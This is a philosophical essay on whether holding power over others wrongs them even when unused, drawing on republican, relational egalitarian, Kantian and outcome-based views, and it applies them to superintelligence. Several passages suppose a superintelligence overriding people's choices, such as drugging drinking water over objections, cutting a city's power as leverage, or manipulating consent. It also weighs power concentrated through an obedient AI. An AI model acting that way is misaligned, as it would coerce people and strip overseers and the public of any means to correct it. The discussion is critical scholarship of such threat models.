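Power does not subordinate anyone, on either reading, if nobody uses, welcomes or fears it. Icardi discusses a version of the gentle giant example in which the giant moves to a hill to avoid troubling the community below. Republicans generally think he still dominates the villagers, but Icardi takes Kolodny to deny that he is their superior. Kolodny also holds that one person can rank beneath another only if they have a genuine relationship, which Icardi explains as either interaction or membership of the same society. The giant has few dealings with the villagers. The relationship requirement also explains why a poor man of an earlier century does not rank beneath a rich man of this one. Jonathan Quong, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *Relational Egalitarianism Is Not About Egalitarian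 Relationships* (2021), similarly argues that generations which never overlap cannot have any relationship, equal or unequal.

The kind slaveholder is a closer case in the strict version, where the man does not know that anyone owns him. The man cannot submit to a power he has never heard of, and the slaveholder never exercises it. Whether the man stands beneath the slaveholder therefore depends on the slaveholder's private attitude. He does if the slaveholder enjoys being an owner, but not if the slaveholder found the deed in a drawer and wishes it did not exist. The man may have a separate complaint against the law, which treats him as property and so ranks him below other people whatever his owner feels, much as the unequal penalties did.

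Comparing matched worlds makes the difficulty plainer. If the slaveholder enjoys the thought that he owns the man, the neighbour in the matching world must enjoy the same thought, so he must falsely believe that he owns the man's double. But according to Pettit, Kolodny counts believed power as well as real power, so the double would be as subordinate to his neighbour as the owned man is to the slaveholder. Leaving aside the two men's legal status, Kolodny's view gives the owned man no complaint that his double lacks. It gives grounds for objecting to how people use a power gap and to their attitudes towards it, even when these do no harm, but not to the gap itself.

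### Machines, gods and aliens

Kolodny says that relations of inferiority hold only between individual, natural persons. In law, a natural person is a human being, not a company. Taken literally, this means that nobody can be subordinate to a machine, a god or an alien. If aliens conquered the earth and kept people as servants, the servants would have a complaint about their chains and working hours, but not about being ranked below the aliens.

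His reason is that he thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether someone has equal, inferior or superior status to Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. In the 2025 replies he repeats the condition and calls it plausible in itself. It is plausible for collectives, because they are made up of people and Kolodny can redirect any complaint to those people. For example, a slave whom a family owns jointly ranks beneath each member of the family. A citizen may likewise rank beneath particular officials, though not beneath the state.

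The same redirection works for some machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes factories where software has replaced human managers. The software assigns workloads and cuts the paid hours of workers who miss its targets, and the workers typically cannot contest its decisions. Kolodny could say that these workers stand beneath the people who own the software and chose to install it. He could not say this about a superintelligence that nobody controlled, because there would be no person behind it.

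Kolodny's examples also do not show that ranking a human beneath a single non-human mind would be a category mistake. A human servant of aliens could take orders from one of them, walk behind it in the street and watch everyone else defer to it. The two would be unequal in power, authority and regard in the ordinary sense. Worshippers who call their god "Lord" may be wrong that he exists, but they know what they mean by putting him above them. Kolodny might reply that he meant "natural" to exclude only collectives and forces of nature. An individual alien, and perhaps a god, would then qualify, but it would be unclear whether a machine did, since it is artificial but not a collective.

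Kolodny traces people's dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals, which human self-consciousness has transformed. This origin may explain why people mind most about their rank among other humans, but it does not justify the condition, because where a concern came from does not determine where it properly applies. Fear of heights presumably evolved among trees and cliffs, but it is just as sensible on a scaffold.

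A better defence would be that ranking wrongs someone only when the two parties are moral equals. Justice Everywhere's *Relational equality and the status of animals* points out that people have given animals very different statuses, revering some as divinities, exterminating others as pests and, in Australia's failed campaign against emus, treating one species as a wartime enemy. Rank can therefore cross species, but many people would say that a dog has no complaint about ranking below its owner, because it is not the owner's moral equal. This defence does not depend on whether the higher party is a natural person, so it would allow the servants to complain about any alien that was not their moral superior. Even a moral superior might have no right to rule them. A saint has no better claim to own slaves than anyone else, and Kolodny lets merit excuse unequal regard but does not say the same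 of unequal power.

Keeping the condition also has a strange political result. Handing every public office to a machine would completely end citizens' subordination to officials, because on the literal reading nobody can rank beneath a machine. Yet all citizens would be equally subject to it. Kolodny could still object, since Pettit reports that he allows subjection to an "alien power" to be objectionable too, though less clearly so than subordination. But that objection is close to the republican complaint he set out to replace.

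He could avoid this by dropping the condition for individual minds and keeping his account of offices. Being subject to an office is tolerable because an office has no purposes beyond those that justify it. That would not be true of an alien governor or a machine with aims of its own. On the amended view, a superintelligence might still stand above people even if it never used its power or took any pleasure in it. It would be enough that they felt grateful to it for leaving them alone.

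## The view that the wrong lies in compelling someone who cannot resist

On this view, having superior power is not wrong, but using it to compel someone who cannot resist is. Many people who hate slavery would say, if pressed, that they hate it for the commands, the whippings and the sales. They would say that a slaveholder who did none of these things would not have wronged his slave, because he would not have made him do anything. This view differs from the outcome view because it holds that compulsion can be wrong even when it leaves the person no worse off.

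The view fits how people ordinarily think about strength. They don't think a boxer in a lift wrongs the other passengers just by being stronger than they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Friedman suggests counting only actual or attempted interference as domination, and Eva Kittay holds that a carer dominates a dependent person only if the carer abuses their power.

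### Independence from another person's choice

Immanuel Kant held that every human being has one innate right, the right to freedom. He defined freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as everyone else can have the same independence. Kant did not say exactly what constraint is. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein has given an influential modern answer, which Wright (2022) describes and criticises in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"*.

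Ripstein thinks people have a right to decide for themselves what purposes to use their own powers for, meaning their bodies, abilities and belongings. Someone who buys the last quart of milk in the shop spoils his neighbour's plans for breakfast, but he only changes the circumstances in which she acts and does not decide for her what to do with her money. He would violate her freedom only if he damaged or restrained her powers, as someone does by handcuffing a pianist, or used them for a purpose she had not chosen.

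In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein argues that harm cannot explain a class of familiar wrongs. His main example is a man who lets himself into a stranger's house while she is out, naps in her bed and leaves no trace. She loses nothing, but he has wronged her because she had the right to decide who used her bed. Ripstein's other example, which Wright retells, is a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoride. The campaigner probably has better teeth as a result, but the dentist has still wronged him.

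A defender of the outcome view can point out that burglars usually do harm, that the owner might have come home early, and that everyone is safer under a law with no exception for burglars who do no damage. These are good reasons for the law, but they do not explain why the owner, if she heard about the nap years later, would think the man owed her in particular an apology. Her distress does not explain it either, since it would come from thinking he had wronged her.

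This does not support the objection to power gaps as such. The man in the bed may be smaller and poorer than the owner, and his wrong was going in. A locksmith who can open every door in the street wrongs nobody by walking down it. The nap is also an event, so a world with it and a world without it differ in what happens and are not matched worlds. One can therefore agree with Ripstein about trespass and still think that a power gap matters only because of the trespasses it leads to.

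### Where this meets the republican view

Kant's "independence" could mean that nobody in fact makes a person's choices for him. Wright quotes Ripstein as saying that a slave "does not set his own ends", which is true of most slaves but not of the man in the strict version of the example, so on this reading his owner has not wronged him. "Independence" could also mean that nobody has the standing to make a person's choices for him, and then the owner's legal right is enough to violate it. Kantians who think every slave is wronged, even one whose master never interferes, need this wider reading. It brings them very close to Pettit, for whom power matters even if nobody exercises it.

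Kantians and republicans also give similar answers about the state. Both accept that some compulsion is rightful, such as a bailiff evicting a tenant under a court order. According to a review of Ripstein's book *Force and Freedom* in the online legal journal Jotwell, Kant held that officials who coerce people by the will of all do not make anyone another person's master. A vigilante who evicted the same tenant would have no such authority, even if he had judged the case exactly as the court did. A superintelligence that enforced good rules simply because it had concluded that they were good would also lack that authority.

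### Changing the world in which people act

Wright doubts Ripstein's explanation of what is wrong with compulsion. Suppose a gunman tells someone to dance or be shot. Ripstein would say that the gunman has chosen for the victim. But Kant himself insisted that nobody can force another person to adopt a purpose. The victim dances to stay alive, not to amuse the gunman, and a prouder person might refuse. Wright concludes that the threat is wrong because of how it restricts the victim's options.

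But buying the last quart of milk also restricts someone's options. Wright argues that it seems harmless only because readers assume the neighbour had no claim to the milk. If she lived in a "food desert", where that shop was her only source of fresh food, she might have one. So we cannot tell who is compelling whom without first knowing what each person is entitled to. Ripstein hoped to derive people's entitlements from their freedom, so his argument is circular if he has to define their freedom by their entitlements. Kyla Ebels-Duggan and Laura Valentini had made similar objections. Wright allows that everyone's right to the use of their own body may reduce the circularity somewhat, but he thinks this right is too limited to support a theory of justice.

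This difficulty rarely matters between ordinary neighbours, because nobody can buy all the milk, but it matters a great deal when one party is overwhelmingly powerful. Imagine a company that lawfully buys every farm, well and road around a town, then offers the townspeople water only if they vote as it tells them. It has not touched anyone or taken anything that belonged to them. By Ripstein's test, it seems only to have changed the world in which they act, unless they already had a right to the water. Yet they have no alternative to accepting, and most people would call that compulsion. Anyone who thinks power is wrong only when it is used to compel people therefore needs to explain what people may claim from the world around them, especially where the power gap is widest.

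### Profiting from someone who cannot refuse

A person with a monopoly on something others need can seem to wrong them even by making an offer that improves their lives. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, imagines a man who finds another in a pit and could easily get him out. He offers to do so for a million euros, or if the trapped man signs a sweatshop contract. The trapped man signs and is better off than he would be in the pit. Vrousalis thinks this is as clear a case of exploitation as any.

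On his account, one person exploits another when, within a systematic relationship between them, he uses the other's vulnerability to extract a net benefit from him. Villagers beside a volcano are vulnerable, but not to another person. The man in the pit is vulnerable to the passer-by because he needs something that only the passer-by can give him, and the passer-by is free to refuse. A kind passer-by would have the same power while he fetched a rope, but he would do nothing wrong if he threw it down without demanding anything in return, as we would expect if the wrong lies in the use of power.

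In *How exploiters dominate* (2019), Vrousalis calls exploitation "a dividend of servitude". He considers it a form of domination, but he defines domination differently from republicans. For him, it means taking advantage of one's power over someone in a way that disrespects that person, so merely having the power is not enough. He rejects Pettit's definition partly because he thinks Pettit never settled which interests power must track to avoid being arbitrary.

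Vrousalis argues that the rescuer would be exploiting the trapped man even if the man had started with a fair share and fallen in after declining cheap insurance against pits. The wrong, on his view, is therefore not simply that the man ends up with less than his fair share. He makes the same point with numbers for how well off each party would be, using the fable of the ant who worked all summer and the grasshopper who sang. When winter comes, Grasshopper needs shelter, and Ant can provide it without becoming worse off.

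| What Ant does | Ant | Grasshopper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Offers shelter in return for sweatshop work | 12 | 2 |
| Offers shelter free | 10 | 3 |

Vrousalis thinks that if Ant decides to help at all, he must not choose the sweatshop, even if he had no duty to help. Someone who judged the options by total welfare would choose the sweatshop, which has the highest total, 14 against 13 for free shelter, while giving priority to the worst off would favor free shelter. So Vrousalis changes the example to make free shelter worth only 2 to Grasshopper. Now Grasshopper does equally well either way, and Ant does better with the sweatshop. If the sweatshop offer is still wrong, the reason cannot be that it leaves Grasshopper with less. Vrousalis says it is wrong because Ant injures Grasshopper's status by treating his need as an opportunity.

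This is a clearer test than the pit, which the outcome view easily explains, because a man who pays a million euros for his rescue is a million euros poorer than if he had got it free. But the revised fable is hard to imagine properly. A reader who hears "sweatshop" pictures long shifts in bad air and, like the participants in the trolley experiments, may not believe the story's claim that Grasshopper would be just as well off there. If we replace "sweatshop" with something like "an hour's sweeping each morning", Ant seems a bit mean, but it is less obvious that he has wronged anyone.

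Vrousalis also thinks exploitation is possible without compulsion. In an example he adapts from the economist John Roemer, a woman owns land that gives her a decent living without any work. Her neighbour, whose land is much better, offers her a job on it. She accepts and ends up slightly richer, while he lives in luxury on the rest of what she produces. She could have refused and still lived decently, so she seems to have nothing to complain about, except perhaps how the land was divided. The trapped man has a stronger complaint because he had no acceptable way to refuse.

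Vrousalis's example of the playground bully is a more useful addition. Other children may do what the bully wants before he asks, to avoid a beating, so he takes advantage of his power without exercising it. This helps with a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Victoria Costa, which is similar to that of Pettit's flattering slave. A woman who charms her husband into leaving her alone has suffered no interference. Vrousalis can say that she still has a complaint if her husband knowingly benefits from her efforts to please him. The same complaint cannot be made against the kind slaveholder of the strict example, because he gets nothing from the man he owns.

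### Consent across a power gap

A powerful party that wanted to avoid compelling anyone would presumably ask permission first. The AI researcher Ramana Kumar argues in *Consent across power differentials* that this may not be enough, because a sufficiently powerful party can manipulate any sign of consent, even inadvertently. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in any setting. If she leaves the paints out, he will want to paint, and if she leaves his boots by the door, he will want to go to the park. She has more or less settled his answer before she asks him what he would like to do.

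Bad motives make the problem worse in advertising or colonial rule, but Kumar thinks a stubborn part of it remains even when someone acts out of love. A single agreement at the start would not solve it either, since people need room to change their minds and to notice things they had overlooked. Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the power gap as far as possible, but doubts anyone could eliminate it.

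Predicting someone's answer is different from causing it. A waiter who knows that a regular customer will have the fish has not ordered for him. A babysitter manipulates a child if she puts his boots by the door to get him to go to the park, but not if that is where the boots are normally kept. This defence gets weaker as the stronger party's foresight improves. A superintelligence that could foresee how people would respond to every possible wording of a question would still have to choose a wording, and would therefore knowingly choose their answer.

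One reader of Kumar's post suggested that the stronger party should avoid learning too much about the weaker, as a parent does who stays out of a teenager's diary. This would help, but it would make the stronger party worse at looking after anybody. Another reader wanted a superintelligence to build an accurate model of him, give the model as much power as it had itself, and negotiate with it as an equal. He might well get good terms, but the agreement would be the model's, not his. The dentist could have used the same defense, saying that a better-informed version of the campaigner would have agreed to the fluoride.

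A wrong of this kind also doesn't have to be deliberate. Vrousalis describes a man who buys a fine coat for very little from someone he takes for an eccentric millionaire. The seller is actually poor and needs the money for food. Vrousalis says that the buyer has unknowingly exploited him. The seller does seem to have lost out because of his hunger, and the buyer to have gained from it, though most people would blame the buyer only if he kept the coat after learning the truth.

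Even clear consent may not make later compulsion acceptable. Vrousalis imagines identical twins, equal in every respect, who freely agree to toss a coin, with the loser becoming the winner's slave for life. Neither twin manipulated the other. Yet if the loser wants to leave ten years later and the winner won't let him, the winner is then compelling him, and it is doubtful that an agreement made at twenty could justify this. People who agreed to create a superintelligence and live under it might be in the loser's position, and their children would not have agreed at all.

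Many universities forbid lecturers to have sexual relationships with students they teach, even if the student agrees. The risk that things will go badly explains these rules better than the idea that a relationship across such a gap is wrong in itself. The rules typically stop applying once the lecturer no longer teaches or marks the student, although he is still just as much older, richer and better read. A comment on Kumar's post makes a related point about bosses and employees, that the difficulty arises when power over someone's career extends into a part of life where it does not belong.

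Some students certainly consent freely to relationships with their lecturers, and some of these couples would have been happy. A rule against all such relationships still makes sense if nobody, including the lecturer, can reliably tell which they are. The rule guards against compulsion as well as harm, since a student who says yes because she is afraid for her degree has been compelled even if the affair turns out well. A lecturer who breaks the rule therefore does wrong even if the student turns out to have been willing, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he hits nobody. Students at least leave the lecturer's power when they graduate, whereas people living under a superintelligence might never be able to give an answer it could trust.

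### Whether the powerless have any claim to justice

In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume argues that a party too weak to resist has no claim to justice. He holds that rules of justice, above all those about property, exist only because they are useful. Nobody would have thought of them if goods were unlimited or if everyone cared about their neighbours as much as themselves, and people rightly set them aside in a shipwreck or a famine. He then imagines rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make humans feel their resentment. Humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would require nothing, because people would suffer no inconvenience from using their power over them, and rules to restrain it would be useless. Hume writes of the creatures' goods that "our permission is the only tenure, by which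 they hold their possessions".

A republican could use that sentence to describe domination. Hume and the republicans agree about the position the creatures would be in, but republicans think it is a grave injustice, while Hume thinks questions of justice do not arise. If Hume is right, compelling a helpless person may be unkind but is never unjust, and a person has fewer grounds for complaint the more helpless he is.

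Hume's own examples make this hard to accept. He says that the great superiority of Europeans over Native Americans tempted them to imagine that they were in this position, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests he thought the colonists were mistaken. But on his theory, their mistake can only have been to overestimate how helpless the Native Americans were. If the Native Americans really had been unable to resist, the colonists would have been right. Hume may well have explained how people came to have rules of property, but as an account of what anyone is owed, his theory fails because under it the people who most need protection have none. Kant avoids this result by holding that people have a right to freedom because they are human, whether or not they can defend it.

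In *Moral strategies at different capability levels*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways of treating others: caring about their welfare, cooperating with them by respecting their goals and dealing with them honestly and fairly, and deferring to them. He thinks that care mainly makes sense towards agents much less capable than oneself, such as animals, cooperation towards those of similar ability, and deference towards those who are much more capable and can be trusted. Unlike Hume, he does not say that the weak have no claim to justice. But a superintelligence that followed his advice would mainly look after people's welfare and give less weight to what they wanted.

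One of Ngo's reasons is close to Kumar's argument. A clever agent can elicit very different preferences from a less clever one by slightly changing what it shows that agent, so it may be unclear which preferences it should respect. Ngo also points out that animals make terrible decisions in unfamiliar surroundings, such as repeatedly running into the road. Kumar, replying to someone who recommended the essay, was very wary of the idea that care suits less capable subjects, because it invites paternalism. One of Ngo's readers objected that happiness is just as easy to manipulate as preferences. Anyone who can create people who want only for grass to be green can also create people who are ecstatic about green grass. Ngo's idea of welfare includes some agency, which weakens the objection but also means that a caring superintelligence could not ignore people's choices.

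Being less capable than someone else is also different from being unable to run one's own life. A dog would be just as bad at judging traffic if there were no humans, whereas an adult who can hold down a job, vote and decide whom to marry keeps those abilities when something cleverer arrives. If Kant's right to freedom depends on being able to set and pursue purposes, as Ripstein's account suggests, then people would keep it however large the gap became. One of Kumar's readers replied that consent matters only because each person is normally the best available judge of his own good, and that he would want a superintelligence devoted to his welfare to keep him away from dangers he could not understand. He is free to ask for that protection, but the campaigner against fluoride had not asked for it.

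### What follows for creating a powerful party

On this view, a superintelligence that could overpower everyone wrongs nobody until it compels someone. Sparrow would therefore have no argument against a machine that answered questions when asked and otherwise left people alone, but he would have a much better argument against one that governed well. Suppose a superintelligence added a harmless drug to the world's drinking water, over many people's objections, and ended heart disease. It would be doing on a large scale what the dentist did to the campaigner. The lives it saved might justify the act, but they would not show that it wronged nobody.

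A superintelligence might also be able to compel many people by doing very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia, discussing Thomas Wartenberg's work, describes an employee who does whatever his boss says because the boss has fired others, though he has never threatened him. Similarly, if a superintelligence once shut down a city's power supply to get its way, every other city would have reason to give it what it wanted without being asked. Its makers would not have wronged anyone merely by building it, but if they had good reason to expect this behavior, the fact that it had not yet compelled anyone would hardly excuse them.

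## The view that a power gap matters only for what it leads to

Anyone who blames the makers of a superintelligence for compulsion they should have expected is already reasoning about consequences. On the outcome view, only consequences matter. Hare's argument for not abolishing slavery in Juba applied this view. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed a similar approach to freedom, and Richard Arneson has applied one to the right to rule.

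Carter and Kramer write about what freedom is. Someone could agree with them and still think that unused power wrongs people in another way, perhaps by insulting them. So their work supports the outcome view mainly as an objection to the republicans' reason for rejecting it.

### How a master reduces freedom

In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2013) uses a very narrow definition, on which a person is unfree to do something only if someone else has made it impossible. If a man's neighbour builds a three-metre wall that he can't climb, he is unfree to enter the garden. If the wall is two metres high and he could climb it with a huge effort, he is free to enter. He is free even if the neighbour opens a door in the wall and credibly threatens to kill him if he comes through. Carter's reason is that threats and offers both work by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of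 $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally have more effect than a $10 fine, yet it seems odd to say that the offer takes away anyone's freedom to park there.

This seems to imply that a master who rules by threats leaves his slave perfectly free. Carter avoids that result by counting combinations of actions, the measure on which Pettit's flattering slave was less free than his neighbour. Someone who can do any one of three things, but no more than one, has three sets of actions open to her, while someone who can do them in any combination has seven. On this measure, a robber who says "Your money or your life" makes his victim less free, because she can still keep her money or walk away but can't do both.

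The chance of interference matters too. Carter thinks it would be absurd to call two people equally free if others have a 99% chance of stopping one and a 1% chance of stopping the other. He therefore takes each set of actions that a person could in principle perform together, multiplies it by the probability that somebody would make it impossible if she tried, and adds up the results. The higher this total, which he calls her expected preclusion, the less free she is. Unused power can raise the total, but only if there is some probability that its holder will use it.

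Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, imagines a man who, much like his gentle giant, could exploit everyone around him but is too shy and reclusive to want to. The man needn't be physically strong; he might have ancestors or talents that would attract eager followers if he let them. Kramer thinks this man barely reduces anyone's freedom, because nobody has to adjust their behaviour to suit him and there is almost no chance that he will seriously interfere with anyone. Republicans have to say that he severely curtails people's freedom, which Kramer considers a distortion.

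Most powerful people are not like the recluse, so Carter and Kramer agree with republicans about nearly every real case. Carter calls this the "equivalent-judgements thesis" in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008). Two people who define freedom differently will still give very similar answers about who is freer than whom, and they will often agree about institutions too. Kramer thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone accumulating the power to oppress (quoted in Carter and Shnayderman, *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, 2018).

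Carter and Shnayderman report two replies that defenders of their view have made to republicans who raise the case of a kind master. The first is that such a master is highly unrealistic. The second is that if he did exist, his slave would not live in precariousness and constant fear, so there would be no reason to call the slave unfree. The second reply is the important one, because republicans know the case is unusual and use it to separate power from its effects. This reply is consistent, but it makes a slave's unfreedom depend on what sort of master he has, which Pettit denies. Examples of ordinary masters can't settle the disagreement, because both theories condemn such masters.

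### Choosing rulers by results

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) holds that a person has a right to political power exactly to the extent that giving it to her has the best consequences overall. He is applying a principle voiced by a character in Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to the people who are good for them. In his view, ordinary citizens have no right by birth to an equal say, just as nobles have no right by birth to rule. He still supports democracy because he thinks it usually produces better results than the alternatives.

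Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, illustrates the principle with five strangers stuck high on a mountain, where the slope is so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers and two are novices. The novices propose that all five vote on the route. The experienced climbers refuse because bad decisions would endanger everyone, and they use their greater strength to force the novices to follow them. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers. He still sides with them when a mistake would lead only to broken bones or a night in the cold, and when the descent takes the rest of their lives.

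The original story is persuasive, but it involves an emergency and a clear difference in skill, and the lifelong version is less persuasive. Over thirty years the novices would learn to climb, and the group would have to decide many things at which the climbers have no special skill, such as where to camp and how to divide the food. Arneson could reply that the novices should then have a say because it would improve the decisions. But if the climbers ignored them and happened to choose just as well, the novices would probably still resent being ignored, and his principle gives them no reason to.

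Arneson adds that distance matters. He does not feel bullied when legislators pass bills he dislikes, and he thinks this is because he never meets them and has little to do with having had a vote. So even someone who objects to one person bossing another about at close quarters can accept a distant ruling elite. This may explain why a tax office feels less oppressive than a domineering husband, but it does not show that the tax office has less power.

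Arneson also uses Pettit's eyeball test against him. He imagines a troll living under a bridge who could stop anyone crossing but is completely resolved not to, and everybody knows this. On Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the travellers. Yet they have no reason to fear him or defer to him, so they seem to pass the test. If a traveller bowed to him, the troll might well feel insulted. Pettit could drop either the test or the claim that the troll dominates anyone, but it is hard to see how he can keep both.

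A government that nobody can control might even reduce domination. Suppose it is the only government able to stop people from bullying their neighbours, and its officials would never abuse their position. Arneson argues that republicans should prefer it to a democracy in which the bullying goes on, because they agree that domination with actual abuse is worse than domination without it. They can accept this argument without accepting the outcome view, which says that uncontrolled power that harms nobody should not count at all. As Arneson points out, someone who judges governments by results can count domination itself, or inequality of rank, among the bad results.

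### A worked example

To see what is at stake between the two positions, suppose ten options matter to a woman, such as where she lives, whom she marries and what she says in public. If she lives among equals, there is a 2% chance that someone will block any given option when she tries to take it. If she lives under a kind master who keeps everyone else in order and rarely meddles himself, the chance is 0.1%.

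She can expect 10 × 0.98 = 9.8 options to be open among equals and 10 × 0.999 = 9.99 under the master. On the outcome view, she is better off under the master if nothing else differs. Carter would count combinations of options instead of single options, but the ranking would be the same for a master who punishes nobody.

To reverse this result, republicans have to treat domination as bad in itself, and as worse than losing 0.19 of an option. That loss is only about 2% of what the woman has, so they can prefer equality here without thinking that domination is terribly bad.

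But they do need to say roughly how bad domination is. Suppose the equals live in a place so violent that somebody blocks each option half the time. The woman can then expect only five of her ten options to be open, and domination would have to be worse than losing 4.99 options for equality to be the better choice. A republican who thought that having a master made all ten options worthless would still choose the violent place, but most people would not. A family fleeing a civil war would hardly refuse refuge in a peaceful absolute monarchy. This suggests that if domination is bad in itself, it is a pro tanto wrong that a large enough gain in safety can outweigh.

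So far we have assumed that the master is certain to stay kind. Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that his kindness ends for good, because he falls ill, loses his money, or dies and leaves everything to someone worse. The chance that it lasts a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a cruel master would block half of the woman's options, her prospects get steadily worse.

| After | Chance that he is still kind | Options she can expect under him | Options she can expect among equals |
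|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 9.94 | 9.8 |
| 4 years | 96% | 9.79 | 9.8 |
| 25 years | 78% | 8.88 | 9.8 |
| 100 years | 37% | 6.83 | 9.8 |

By the fourth year, her prospects are slightly worse under the master than among equals. This is still an argument about outcomes, because the calculation would be the same if the danger came from a river, though it seems to support republicans, who have always warned against relying on goodwill. Suppose the woman lives behind a dyke that has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a flood would take away half her options. She would have as much reason to move away from the river as from the master, though nobody would say that the river dominates her while the dyke holds.

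### The danger that values will drift

Much of the argument about powerful AI concerns this yearly risk. On the internet forum LessWrong, a writer called cousin_it argues that people should stop accepting a power imbalance on condition that the stronger party is benevolent. Its values might always drift, and no known mathematics rules this out. To correct a powerful agent against its wishes, people would need power of their own to influence it. He concludes that keeping a powerful thing benevolent is the same problem as spreading power out, and that an imbalance is "dangerous in itself".

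By "in itself," cousin_it means that the imbalance is dangerous however good the stronger party is now. His objection is therefore to the chance of harm, unlike the similar-sounding republican one. Proof that a superintelligence could never change its values would remove this objection but not Sparrow's, because Sparrow thinks that even a permanently friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

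The two problems are also not quite the same. A designer who made an agent's values stable from the start would not need to influence it later. Spreading power also creates more chances for someone's values to drift. If a hundred people hold equal power and each has an independent 1% chance of turning cruel in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The argument for spreading power therefore works only where the others can stop anyone who turns cruel.

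cousin_it thought that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism were the largest atrocities in history, and that they owed more to unequal power than to fanaticism. Someone who co-wrote an essay on fanaticism replied that cousin_it had this the wrong way round. He argued that destructive wars are more likely when several parties have similar power, because a weaker side facing overwhelming force gives in or loses quickly. His example was the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was exceptionally far ahead of every other country and wars between states were rare. On this account, the values of whoever holds the power matter most.

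Both sides are again arguing about outcomes. The American example shows that dominance can coincide with fewer wars between states, but it is weak evidence that dominance is safe. The genocide in Rwanda and a very deadly war in Congo both took place in those years. American power also had real limits, because several other countries had nuclear weapons. Twenty-five years is also too short a period to judge drift well. In the worked example, the master has a 78% chance of staying kind for twenty-five years, but he will probably not stay kind for a century.

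### AI that obeys a few people

In 2026, cousin_it and another LessWrong writer, Seth Herd, debated what would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a small group. In that case, the powerful party would be a human ruler served by the AI. Both writers would prefer that nobody built such an AI, or that it followed good values instead of orders. They disagreed about whether giving such powerful, obedient AI to a few people would be worse than giving it to many.

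cousin_it argued from history that subjects usually fare worse the more absolute the power over them. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well while his officials in the Congo committed atrocities. The ruler was the same, and cousin_it thinks the difference in his power over the two peoples explains most of the difference in how he treated them. He also expects rulers to demand an AI that never contradicts them, and that its flattery would gradually detach them from other people.

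In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, Herd replies that no ruler in history has had secure power. Kings feared rivals who might torture them and their families, and they needed their subjects' labour. Leopold's regime, for example, brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Herd argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need neither rubber nor anyone's labour, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

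Herd also blames much of the suffering under dictators on bad information. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with an honest superintelligence would be better informed. Herd therefore thinks secure power "probably purifies", because people tend to behave better when they are safe and well informed, and over centuries they would become better people.

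Herd estimates a 90 to 99% chance of good to very good results if one person gains lasting control, and a 1 to 10% chance of very bad ones. For example, a sadist could take power, a decent ruler could fail to ever correct a huge moral mistake, or a vain ruler could interfere with people's minds to make them admire him. Herd describes his reasoning as uncertain and the support from psychology as indirect.

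One reader objected that Herd's own examples count against him. In Herd's account, Russian nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money and seldom out of sadism. The reader thought this showed only that the nobles were willing to hurt people whenever they gained by it, which is ordinary wickedness. Herd answered that profit would no longer be a motive. But rulers want things other than profit, as Herd's own example of a vain ruler shows, and a person who has never cared much about others may not start just because caring now requires little sacrifice. If Herd dismisses the historical evidence because secure power is new, he must also admit that this newness makes his own forecast less reliable.

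His case against spreading the power is stronger. If millions of people had an AI that could invent weapons and build a better AI, defence would have to beat attack in every field. cousin_it expected defence to keep up, with one person's AI curing the virus that another's had designed. Herd thinks preventing disaster would eventually require watching everyone, which would again concentrate overwhelming power, this time in whoever did the watching. If he is right, the ninety-nine could not stop the one, and the usual argument for spreading power would fail.

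Republicans would still object to even the best of Herd's rulers. Herd imagines him hearing people call him a tyrant and asking his AI whether they have a point. This may well make him a better ruler, but he would listen because he chose to, and his subjects could do nothing if he stopped. This is also why Sparrow rejected the superintelligence that consults people.

### What people will pay to decide for themselves

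Economists have tested whether people care who makes a decision, apart from how it turns out. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately estimated how likely each was to get it right. If they had cared only about money, these estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

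One explanation is that people dislike depending on others, and another is that they enjoy betting on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* mentions a preference for betting on oneself as one reason researchers may overestimate people's confidence. The partner in the quiz also had little power over the participant, since he had no say in what the participant did and could affect the participant's earnings only by getting a question right or wrong.

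Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied a relation closer to the one republicans care about. A participant could make a decision about a risky project himself or hand it over to another participant. He had to state the minimum effort the other person must put into the project for him to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to him. The researchers then offered him the same two sets of chances as plain lotteries, in which nobody decided anything. If he cared only about the money, the two lotteries should have been worth the same to him. For a large majority, the lottery that matched handing the decision over was worth more, which means they had been demanding extra money to give up control.

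This could still mean that people like being in charge. The participant's decision affected the other person's earnings as well as his own, so he may have valued power over someone else. If he instead disliked having another person decide his outcome, that would fit republicanism better, although republicans also object to someone who could interfere but never does. The preference also seems to vary with circumstances. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly often put no measurable value on decision rights for their own sake, while teams that quarrelled valued them very highly.

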